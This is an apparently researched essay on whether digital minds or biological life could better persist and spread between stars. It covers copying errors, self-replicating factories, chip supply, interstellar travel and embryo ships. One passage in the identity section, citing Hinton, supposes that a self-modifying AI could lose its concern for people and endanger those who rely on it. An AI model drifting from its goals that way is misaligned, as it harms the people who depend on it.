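The *E. coli* figure comes from *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, which used DNA sequences from bacteria in a 40,000-generation experiment. At that rate, a bacterium with 4.6 million letters of DNA makes one wrong letter in about 2,400 divisions. The human figure, from *A NHEJ1 mutator allele influencing germline mutation rates sex-specifically in humans*, is higher partly because each human generation involves many cell divisions. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* estimates that the polymerases alone would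 make about 120,000 errors each time a human cell divides, and that proofreading and repair reduce these to about one per genome.

Computers can copy data even more accurately. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights would fill eight trillion DNA letters, and copying it with one error in 10 billion letters would introduce about 800 errors. A computer can compare the new file with the original, or check it against a short digital fingerprint, and copy it again if anything differs. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance of missing a random error is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>.

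Life compensates for copying errors by making many copies. A human body has trillions of cells that carry the person's genome, and a species has many individuals. Natural selection also removes many harmful errors and spreads the few useful ones, so some inaccuracy helps life adapt. But DNA preserves the instructions for growing a brain and almost nothing the brain later learns. Digital minds have an advantage here, because a copy of a model's weights includes what the model has learned.

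### When every copy has the same flaw

Identical copies are likely to fail in the same way, so voting among them may not correct the error. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance units on its first flight in 1996, one as a backup. Both ran the same software, and the same error shut them down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

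Malicious software could do more damage, because its makers can design it to spread. The physician John Sotos considers this danger in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), a paper mainly about engineered diseases. In his model, *E* independent people or groups each have the means to end a civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in a given year. The civilisation has an even chance of lasting more than about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. With a million actors and a one-in-a-billion yearly chance for each, that is 700 years.

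Sotos says the model could also apply to networked machine intelligences threatened by epidemic malware. He thinks they might be easier to wipe out than living things, because designed software is probably less diverse than evolved organisms. He also cites J. Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), which uses a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Cohen to conclude that no algorithm can stop all possible invasive self-replicating software. Sotos leaves open whether the theorem strictly applies.

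The model is pessimistic, since it assumes that the first attack always succeeds and the threat never shrinks. Cohen's theorem also doesn't rule out defences that stop most attacks. But the worry about a lack of diversity is sound, and it applies to life too. Growers in Latin America raised genetically identical Gros Michel bananas until a fungus ruined the crop in the mid-twentieth century.

One defence against shared errors is to make the copies different. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written versions of one program, and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. People seem to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Minds with different designs also could not pool what they learn by averaging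 their weights.

Another defence is isolation, because malware cannot reach a backup that has no connection to anything else. Sotos treats each planet as a separate civilisation for this reason. A machine society could restore its minds from such a backup after an attack, whereas nobody can restore people who have died in a plague. But the restored minds would have the same weakness until someone fixed it. Malware would also use the same connections that let minds share knowledge, so a backup cut off from them misses everything the other copies have learned since.

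### Kowald's argument that probes would wear out

Errors could also build up slowly from one generation of machines to the next. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Axel Kowald, a researcher on ageing, argues that this could happen in the parts of self-replicating probes. Even with a perfect blueprint, a slightly inaccurate machine makes slightly worse parts, and a probe built from those parts makes worse ones still. Cells face the same danger because ribosomes, which make proteins, are themselves partly made of protein.

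Kowald illustrates this with what he calls a toy model. A probe of generation *n* works at a fraction *S* of full quality and takes *T* years to copy itself:

$$S(n) = q^n, \qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n) - S_d}$$

Here *q* is the share of quality that survives each round of copying, *k* sets the overall speed, and *S<sub>d</sub>* is the quality below which copying stops. Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, so each generation loses 5%, and *S<sub>d</sub>* at 10% of full quality. The first copy takes about 500 years. Each probe then travels five light years to the next star at 1% of the speed of light, which takes another 500 years.

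The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. They stop after about 45 generations, less than 225 light years from home, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

This result depends heavily on the 5% loss, which Kowald chose for illustration. With a loss of 0.1%, the same formula gives a limit of about 11,500 light years. With a loss of 0.01%, the limit is about 115,000, enough to cross the galaxy.

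Strong error correction could also prevent the decline. Digital fingerprints would keep the blueprint intact, and each probe could measure its new parts against the blueprint instead of copying its own worn ones. It could check its measuring tools against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same everywhere. Less accurate tools can also make more accurate ones. For example, toolmakers have long made very flat plates by scraping three rough ones against each other in turn, without needing a flat one to start.

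Kowald accepts that such a probe is possible. He explains that above a certain accuracy, errors settle at a stable level instead of growing, much as they do below von Neumann's threshold, and that living cells normally work in this range. His remaining argument is that checking parts takes time and equipment, so builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer faster, less accurate probes that explore only nearby stars. This is plausible for mortal builders, but much weaker for machines that expect to last millions of years and would benefit from the extra checking.

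### Whether a learning mind stays the same

Error correction needs a correct version to restore. When a cosmic ray flips a bit, the stored copy shows what the bit should be. But learning changes the weights on purpose, and a fingerprint can show that a weight has changed but not whether the change was an improvement.

A frozen backup preserves a mind exactly but contains nothing the mind learns afterwards, so the two grow less alike as the mind keeps learning. Neural networks can also lose old skills when they train on new tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After a million years of learning, a mind might have little in common with its original version.

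The philosopher John Locke held that a person stays the same as far back as their memory reaches. Thomas Reid objected that an old general may remember being a young officer, and the officer may have remembered being a boy, although the general has forgotten being the boy. One common answer is that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make them the same person. By that standard, a machine could remain the same mind through enormous changes. But it could change so much that calling it "immortal" would tell us little about what had survived, and its history would be more like a family line than one long life.

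A machine's goals could change too. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton urged developers to give AI systems a lasting concern for people, but questioned whether it would endure in systems that can rewrite their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). A machine could keep all its memories, and so remain the same mind by Locke's standard, but lose that concern. People who depended on its goodwill would then be in danger.

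## Whether machines can build more machines without people

Backups and spare parts can keep a digital mind going only while somebody makes new hardware, and today that takes people. This may be the weakest part of the claim that machines will outlast and outspread life. A bacterium contains all the machinery it needs to copy itself. Its ribosomes build proteins from instructions in its genes, and those proteins carry out the rest of the copying, including building more ribosomes. In warm, rich broth, an *E. coli* cell can divide every 20 minutes. No machine can copy itself from raw materials. The few robots that copy themselves assemble parts that people have made, as Borgue and Hein (2020) point out in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*.

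Computer chips are at the other extreme. Chipmakers start with very pure silicon, refined from quartz, and put each wafer through hundreds of steps over several months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print with it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that Zeiss polishes in Germany. Chip plants also need special gases, light-sensitive chemicals, and skilled people to install and repair the equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes an estimate that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips.

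### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

Some people have argued that no machine could copy itself, because it would have to contain a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies its tape into the new machine without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

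Self-copying is therefore logically possible. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, identifies the weakness of von Neumann's model as its assumption that finished parts are readily available. A real machine on the Moon or an asteroid would have to make them from rock.

### Closure and the last few per cent

The share of its own parts, by mass, that a self-copying factory can make without imports is called its closure. Engineers call the imported parts "vitamin parts", because a factory needs only a small amount of them but cannot work without them. (Humans lack full closure too, as Freitas and Merkle note, since most other vertebrates make their own vitamin C.)

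Suppose a seed factory of mass *M* and closure *C* grows to *N* times its original mass. It then needs imports of:

$$(1-C)(N-1)M$$

For a thousandfold growth, the imports are roughly as follows.

| Closure | Imports, in multiples of the seed's mass | Imports for a 100-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 30,000 tonnes |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 40 | 4,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 100 tonnes |

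Half of these imports go into the last doubling, so the need for them grows as fast as the factory. Shipments from Earth might meet that need for a while on the Moon, but a probe at another star would have no supplier. If it had 96% closure and brought its own weight in vitamin parts, it and its descendants could make 25 copies in total before the parts ran out.

In a conference paper on the NASA work, Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that several early studies of space factories estimated that 90 to 96% closure was achievable. But those factories were not meant to copy themselves, and the remaining few per cent are much harder to achieve.

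Rare elements are one reason. Freitas and Zachary calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to make each kilogram of new factory. For each element, the amount is *O*/(*E* × *I*), where *O* is the element's share of the factory, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the share of it that the chemical plant recovers. The total is the largest of these amounts.

A factory made from the 84 elements that American industry used would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory, and might take centuries to copy itself. A factory designed around 18 elements would need only 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would supply more than 90% of the materials needed. These figures cover only raw materials, and making a working chip from pure elements takes many more steps.

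Another reason is that a part may require a new machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. If each part adds an average of *m* new parts to the list of parts needed, the full list is 1/(1 − *m*) times as long as the original. The list doubles if *m* is 0.5, becomes 100 times as long if *m* is 0.99, and never ends if *m* is 1 or more. Earth's industry as a whole shows that the list does end, but that industry includes billions of people. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, and this is still unknown.

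A high closure figure can also mislead, because it counts parts by mass, regardless of how hard they are to make. If chips made up a thousandth of a factory's mass, the factory could reach 99.9% closure without being able to make a single chip.

### Four designs and where their chips come from

The NASA study proposed landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Other robots would dig up soil for chemical plants to separate, and machines would cast, cut and assemble parts under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed would produce another 100 tonnes of equipment every year.

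If each factory built its own copy, total output after 18 years would be about 13 million tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary also calculated a faster schedule, in which every machine always helps build the next copy. Output would then be 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly that of all human industry at the time. The 300-fold difference comes entirely from assuming that the machines work together perfectly.

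The study described its numbers as "crude estimates". The one-year copying time and the 100 tonnes were both trial values, and the 100 tonnes was chosen partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. The design included a section for making electronics, but the study did not show that a chip plant and everything it depends on would fit into 100 tonnes.

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) avoid this problem by not trying to copy the first factory. A small set of advanced machines from Earth would build a larger but cruder set from poor alloys. Each generation would make better equipment than the one before, taking lunar industry from the equivalent of the 1700s to the present in a few decades. People on Earth would operate the robots remotely until the robots could work alone.

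In a spreadsheet model of lunar industry, landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years produces an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes and building faster produces as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Chips are the last components to be made on the Moon. The third generation of equipment makes 90% of its electronics by mass, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. If chips always had to come from Earth, the mass launched would keep growing exponentially.

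These percentages are targets that Metzger and colleagues set, and the model does not show how to reach them. They expected that after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The model also depends on printing speed. Commercial 3D printers made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour. At that rate, a generation could take ten years, long enough for many machines to fail. The model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

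Borgue and Hein propose a more modest probe that weighs less than 100 kilograms and copies only part of itself. It collects metal powder from one kind of asteroid and an organic binder from another, mixes them into a clay, prints parts from the clay, and bakes them solid. The chips, solar cells, lasers and wiring come from Earth.

They estimate that the probe could copy about 70% of its mass (47 of 70 kilograms). This is probably a little high, because it counts all the mining and printing equipment, even though they say elsewhere that the equipment's circuits and cables would come from Earth. A thousand such probes would need at least 23 tonnes of imported parts. The design might be worthwhile for a mission that needs more than about a dozen probes in the solar system, but the probes could spread only as far as those parts could be supplied.

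In *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, proposes doing without computer chips because, he argues, they are impossible to make from lunar material. The Moon is short of the chemicals normally used, and chipmaking needs tightly controlled conditions, extreme temperatures and hugely expensive plants. His argument seems right for a small early factory but is less convincing for a large lunar industry, which could recycle its chemicals and, as Metzger and colleagues point out, get carbon and nitrogen from ice at the poles.

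Ellery would use vacuum tubes, the glass switches in the first electronic computers. They need only a few materials, such as nickel, tungsten and glass, which he thinks a factory could get from rock and meteorites on the Moon. But tubes are far larger than transistors. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, used about 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts. A large AI chip has more than ten billion transistors. A machine with ten billion tubes would weigh 14 million tonnes and draw 86 gigawatts, at ENIAC's weight and power per tube.

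He therefore proposes printing analog neural networks, which need fewer parts than a conventional computer for the same task. His team simulated one with six neurons and aims to use such a network to steer a small rover. Even if this worked on a much larger scale, it would give up the main advantage of digital minds, because what an analog network learns is lost when its hardware fails.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) applies the same preference for simple technology to a whole factory. He assumes that each 20-tonne module would need 2 megawatts, preferably from a nuclear reactor running on lunar thorium or uranium. At that rate, a 100-tonne factory would need 10 megawatts, near the top of the range that the NASA team estimated for its seed. He argues that a simple machine able to build anything could then build more complex ones. This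 is possible in principle, but the machine would still need the materials and tools for each step.

### What exists in 2026

Robots have helped build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by 100 people. Fanuc has since run production for weeks at a time with nobody on the factory floor. In modern chip plants, vehicles on ceiling tracks carry the wafers from machine to machine. But people still repair the equipment, and both kinds of plant depend on deliveries from a huge number of suppliers.

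Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that weak AI was the main limit on self-copying probes. AI has since improved enough to make planning and control a smaller obstacle, but the probes would still lack a plant to make their own chips.

Manufacturing from lunar soil is still at the testing stage. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is developing equipment called Blue Alchemist to make solar cells, cables and oxygen from the soil. Aerospace America reported that the equipment had passed a NASA design review and that the company planned a full autonomous test in vacuum chambers on Earth in 2026.

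Computers in orbit have done useful work, but on a small scale. Li and colleagues describe a European satellite that used AI to discard cloudy pictures, and commercial computers that ran on the International Space Station. Telemetry from the Chinese research satellite BUPT-1 showed that heat and available power limited its computing. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet assembled the full system an orbital data centre would need.

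The announced plans are far larger. In March 2026 SpaceX, the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, all Musk companies, announced Terafab, a chip plant in Austin, Texas. It is meant to make enough AI chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times the world's production rate at the time, with roughly 80% of them going to orbit. In June SpaceX presented AI1, a data-centre satellite with a solar wingspan of about 70 metres and 120 kilowatts of computing. The company wants permission for up to a million such satellites. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) collects these figures and describes them as commercial ambitions, not engineering results.

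Musk has estimated that space will be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. Van Berkel, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, checked this independently and found it might be true for some work. A one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build. Launching the same computing power would cost about $2 billion if SpaceX's Starship rocket brings the price down to $200 a kilogram and each tonne of satellite supplies 100 kilowatts, as Musk claims. The satellites van Berkel lists supply about half as much power per tonne, which would double the launch cost, but launch would still be a small part of the total cost.

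Answering users' questions in orbit could therefore be affordable, as long as each model fits on one satellite. Training a large model there would be far more expensive, because thousands of satellites would have to repeatedly average their changes to the weights. With today's laser links, the two halves of a network of 8,000 satellites could exchange thousands of times less data than the two halves of a network of 8,000 racks in a building. Van Berkel estimates very roughly that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times more than on the ground, and thinks that closing the gap even in ten years is optimistic. SpaceX warned investors in a filing that its timeline "involves unproven or new innovations".

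Computing in space would still depend on Earth. The satellites last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, so a constellation of a million would need 200,000 new ones every year. SpaceX eventually wants to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon, but the chips would presumably come from Earth.

### Living things as builders

Freitas and Merkle argue that the chip problem applies to large machines and might disappear at the scale of molecules. They cite the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a robot arm of about four million atoms. The arm would place a million atoms a second, so it could assemble its own mass in about four seconds. Nobody has built such an arm, and the only working molecular factories today are living cells.

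Cells can copy themselves very quickly. With unlimited food, a population of bacteria that started from one cell and doubled every hour would outweigh NASA's 100-tonne seed in less than three days. No real environment could feed them for that long, and closure always depends on the surroundings. *E. coli* grows quickly in broth because the broth supplies water and ready-made food. Lunar soil is dry and contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so bacteria there would need ice from the poles and a warm, pressurised container.

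Inside such a container, they could do some of the factory's work. Mining companies already use bacteria to get copper out of low-grade ore. In 2019 an experiment led by Charles Cockell of the University of Edinburgh grew bacteria on basalt aboard the International Space Station, and one species extracted rare earth elements about as well in weightlessness as in simulated Earth gravity. Engineered microbes can also make plastics and other chemicals. Diatoms, a kind of algae, build glass shells with patterns finer than a thousandth of a millimetre, but no organism makes pure silicon or a transistor.

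A mixed system could use machines and living things where each works best. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a proposal for a dome on the Moon where robots would control the pressure and temperature. Microbes would get energy from the soil and make food for fungi, and the fungi would give off carbon dioxide for algae. The robots would need supplies from Earth, but the living part could grow and repair itself. This is a serious objection to the idea that only machines can industrialise space, though it remains a proposal, and a leak could kill everything in the dome.

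Cells might also do some of the thinking. A human brain grows from a single cell without a chip factory, although nobody can yet grow a brain to order or back one up. A probe could carry a few kilograms of chips for work that needs exact copying, and use living tissue, regrown from local material, for other jobs. The chips would eventually wear out, but the probe would need far fewer of them than an all-electronic one.

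## Crossing the distance between stars

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light years away. At Voyager 1's speed, the trip would take some 75,000 years. Three kinds of traveller might do better: a ship of living people, a machine probe, and a machine that carries frozen embryos or genetic data and grows people when it arrives.

### Speed and energy

The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed:

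$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Going ten times as fast therefore takes a hundred times the energy. (Close to the speed of light the formula gives too low a figure, and the last row of the table allows for this.)

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Time to Proxima Centauri | Time across the galaxy | Energy per kilogram (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (Voyager 1) | 75,000 years | 1.8 billion years | 1.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
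| 0.067% (Parker Solar Probe, near the Sun) | 6,300 years | 150 million years | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 1% | 420 years | 10 million years | 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 12% (Daedalus, a 1970s design) | 35 years | 830,000 years | 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 20% (Breakthrough Starshot's goal) | 21 years | 500,000 years | 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

At 1% of light speed, a 10-kilogram probe has 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy, about what a large power station produces in half a day. A 100,000-tonne ship at the same speed has ten million times as much, roughly the energy the world uses in nine months.

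These figures leave out engine losses and braking, which can take far more energy than the motion itself. Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, describes Daedalus, a fusion-powered probe designed by members of the British Interplanetary Society. It would have burned 50,000 tonnes of fuel to send 450 tonnes past a nearby star, and it could not have stopped there.

### How many people a ship needs

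Hein (2016) estimates in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* that a crewed ship would have a mass of around 100 tonnes per person. A 100,000-tonne ship would then hold about 1,000 people, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated 6,300-year voyages in a ship with room for 500 people. In each simulated year, chance determined who died and who had children, and in year 2,500 a disaster struck 30% of those on board.

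The rules about births mattered more than the size of the crew. When women had two children on average regardless of conditions on board, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years, because two children each did not make up for infertility and early deaths. Marin and Beluffi then let the rule change from year to year. Women could have about three children while the ship had room, nobody could conceive once it was 90% full, and relatives could not have children together. Under these rules, a starting crew of 50 survived about half the time, and a crew of 98 survived in all 100 runs. (A hundred successes still leave room for a true failure rate of two or three per cent.)

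The anthropologist Cameron Smith got a much larger number for a much shorter trip. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) calculated that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough for a voyage of 150 years, or about five generations, and recommended 40,000.

The estimates differ mainly because Marin and Beluffi wanted the smallest crew whose descendants could arrive without inbreeding, while Smith wanted a large and varied population to arrive in good health, even after a severe catastrophe on the way. "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" he asked a NASA working group, according to Space.com's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* Smith has also given 10,000 as a minimum, which Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) illustrates as five ships carrying 2,000 people each.

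Smith allowed for mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants in small groups. Marin and Beluffi did not, so they call a crew of 98 a lower limit. They criticize Smith for multiplying statistics together instead of simulating many voyages.

Smith and Marin later co-wrote *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which suggests housing people in villages of about 1,000. The villages could travel together but close their doors during an epidemic. In one of Smith's simulations of separate villages, a random disaster left one village with too few people of the right age to find partners, and it never recovered. The paper sketches a ship of eight villages with about 4,000 people in total.

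Genetic diversity may not be the limit, since a crew could carry frozen sperm and eggs from thousands of donors in a small freezer. Skills are harder to store, because every generation has to train new doctors, farmers and engineers. Hein and colleagues also expect a very large ship to need several parts repaired or replaced every second. No human crew could keep up, so a ship of living people would also need very capable machines.

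### Closed life support and the Hyperion designs

A crew also has to recycle its air, water and food for centuries. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) reviews attempts to do this on Earth. Soviet researchers in Krasnoyarsk kept crews in a sealed habitat for up to 180 days. Biosphere 2 in Arizona had serious trouble with its air and harvests. The Chinese Yuegong-1 experiment ran for about a year, though it is unclear whether it recycled everything. A voyage at 1% of light speed would last about 400 times as long.

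The most recent ship designs come from Project Hyperion, a competition run by the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British non-profit. It asked for a habitat that could support a society through a 250-year voyage. *Project Hyperion Competition Results* (Davies, 2025) describes the winners, announced in July 2025. First prize went to Chrysalis, a cylinder 58 kilometres long for 1,000 people, give or take 500. Its designers assume fusion engines, a speed of 1% of the speed of light and a trip of about 400 years. They would first have three or four generations live in sealed habitats in Antarctica, to select and prepare the crew. The third-placed team put a rotating ring inside a hollowed-out asteroid to block cosmic rays.

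The competition focused on living conditions and mostly left propulsion aside, so the designs do not show that such a ship could make the trip. Chrysalis would also weigh far more than 100,000 tonnes. Hein and colleagues think very large crewed ships will be too expensive to build until after 2300.

### Hein's AI probe

A machine needs no farms, but a powerful computer and the equipment to run it are heavy. In his 2016 paper, Hein estimated the mass of a probe whose computer could match a human brain, which he took to mean 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second. Extrapolated to about 2050, his figures were 40 tonnes for the computer, 100 tonnes for solar cells, 100 tonnes for radiators to shed the heat, and 20 tonnes for everything else. The total, 260 tonnes, is more than twice his figure for keeping one person alive on a starship. The machine still has an advantage, because one mind could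 make the trip alone, whereas people have to travel in hundreds or thousands.

Hein's estimate now looks too high. He allowed 100 megawatts for the computer, but a single rack of chips drawing about a thousandth of that can run a large AI model. The computer and its power supply might weigh only a few tonnes.

A probe meant to settle a star system needs a factory. If the factory were as heavy as NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed, the probe would weigh between 100 and 360 tonnes, and the crewed ship would need roughly 300 to 1,000 times as much energy. This is still a big advantage for the machine, but it is much smaller than that of a 10-kilogram probe, which would need one ten-millionth of the ship's energy but could only observe the system, not build anything there.

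### What happened to Breakthrough Starshot

The best-known plan to build an interstellar probe is Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million for early research. A bank of lasers on Earth would push a sail a few metres wide, carrying a spacecraft about as heavy as a paperclip, to 20% of light speed in ten minutes. In that time the lasers would put out about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, more than ten times the kinetic energy a two-gram craft would gain.

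The project is now on hold. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reported that most of the money never arrived. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, replied that the project paused in 2024 to reorganise and was never cancelled. He estimates that it spent $25 million and calls the magazine's figure of $4.5 million absurd. Benford led the sail team for several years, so he has a stake in the argument, but both accounts agree that no large programme is running.

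They also agree that lasers cost far too much. At Scientific American's price of $100 a watt, 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. Starshot needs a price of a few cents a watt. It would also need to combine the beams of about 100 million lasers, and researchers have combined tens in a laboratory.

Even a successful Starshot probe could not settle another star system, because it has no way to slow down. It would cover a distance equal to the width of Earth's orbit in under an hour and a half. The aim is to send back 100 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, which could take decades, according to *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026).

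### Dust, braking and silence from home

At 1% of light speed, a 0.2-milligram grain of dust hits a spacecraft with about 800 kilojoules, roughly the energy of a grenade. At 20%, a grain of only 0.0004 milligrams hits just as hard, and small grains are far more common than large ones. Starshot's researchers found that dust might pass through a sail as thin as theirs with little damage, and the craft could also fly edge-on. A heavy probe would need a shield in front.

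Hein suggests that a spacecraft could stop without carrying fuel by using magnetic and electric sails, which would push against the thin gas around the target star. Nobody has tested either at near these speeds.

Help from home would come too late for most emergencies. A reply from Earth would reach a probe at Proxima Centauri eight and a half years after the probe sent its message, compared with two days for Voyager 1. The probe would have to operate on its own, which is why Hein wants a powerful AI on board. But his design runs on sunlight, so the AI could run at full power only near a star. During the centuries in between, simpler systems would have to deal with any faults, whereas a human crew would be awake to respond.

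### Armstrong and Sandberg's six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation based around a single star could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The expansion of the universe puts the rest permanently out of range.

They think a 30-gram payload, including its AI, could copy itself from the material of an asteroid, because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. Their upper limit for the payload is 500 tonnes, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

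The energy to launch the probes would come from the Sun. Robots would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors. Each new collector would power more mining, so the work would speed up, and the planet would be gone in about 31 years. The swarm would capture a third of the Sun's output, and launchers in space would convert half of that into the probes' motion, so the probes would need fuel only to stop.

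| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking engine | Launch mass with a 30-gram payload | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

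The launch times hold only if all the swarm's power goes to the launchers. They cover sending two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, to allow for losses to dust.

The heavy payload takes about 17 million times as much energy, but the few thousand years this requires are negligible on a cosmic scale. The result depends more on self-copying, because both the swarm and the settlement of each new galaxy need machines that can build everything they need, and nobody knows how to make one.

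Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about braking and dust the weakest. For braking they use the rocket equation in its relativistic form:

$$\frac{v}{c} = \tanh\left(\frac{u}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here *v* is the speed to lose, *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the masses before and after braking. Their fission engine has an exhaust speed of about 4% of light speed. Stopping from 1% of light speed would add 29% to the launch mass, but stopping from 50% would multiply it by about a million. They also assume that the engine gets 90% of the possible energy out of its fuel. If it got only 50% of that energy, the 35-tonne probe would have to weigh about 3,400 tonnes.

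The number of probes needed to get one past the dust is:

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's frontal area, and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the fastest probes this gives 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would give about 700 trillion per galaxy.

They also assume the front of the probe measures only one square centimetre. This is conceivable for a 5-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne probe that narrow would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. The heavier probes would therefore have to be wider and would need shields, which the calculation leaves out.

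The paper says little about two more difficulties. At Starshot's acceleration, 40,000 times Earth's gravity, a launcher would have to push a probe for 35 million kilometres to reach half the speed of light. The farthest probes would also have to start working again after billions of years in space, where no machine has yet lasted a century. The paper makes a good case that the energy required would not stop a civilisation that already had such machines. The case is stronger within a single galaxy, where slower probes would be enough.

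### Machines that carry living things

Even if machines can travel between stars more easily, biological life could still settle other star systems, because machines can carry it. Armstrong and Sandberg allow that their replicator might be made of engineered cells. A gram of bacteria contains about two trillion cells, and in 2011 Japanese researchers found that some bacteria can grow at 400,000 times Earth's gravity, ten times Starshot's acceleration. It is therefore hard to argue that microbes could not travel between the stars.

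People could travel in a similar way, as frozen embryos. Ten thousand early embryos weigh less than a tenth of a gram, so most of the mass would go into protecting them. A shield of rock three metres thick around a freezer half a metre wide would weigh just under 400 tonnes. With an AI and a factory, the ship might weigh less than 1,000 tonnes, a hundredth of the mass of the crewed ship. The machines would build homes from local material before thawing the embryos.

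Genetic data would be lighter still. A human genome takes up about 800 megabytes, so 10,000 of them would fit on one large disk drive, with error correction to keep them intact. A transmitter on Earth could also send them by laser to machines that had already arrived, as it could a digital mind. But someone would then have to turn the data into living cells. By 2025 researchers had made synthetic versions of all the chromosomes of baker's yeast, which total about 12 million letters of DNA. A human genome has three billion letters, and it would have to be put into an egg cell to develop into an embryo.

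Frozen embryos avoid that problem but still need a womb. In 2017, doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, and in 2021 a team in Israel grew mouse embryos in bottles for about six days, roughly a third of a mouse pregnancy. Nobody has yet grown a mammal from embryo to birth outside a body.

Then someone has to raise the children. Hein mentions a 2012 proposal by Adam Crowl and colleagues to give the job to an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can handle any kind of problem a person can. The children would need more than food, warmth and safety. In Romania, researchers randomly chose some young children in orphanages to move to foster families. Those who stayed later had lower IQs and more trouble forming close relationships than those who moved.

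A machine might do better than an overworked orphanage, since it could give every child constant attention and never leave. But nobody knows whether a baby can form a healthy bond with a machine, and a proper test would mean raising children without human parents, which would be hard to justify. The problem would be worst for the first generation, because its members could later raise children themselves.

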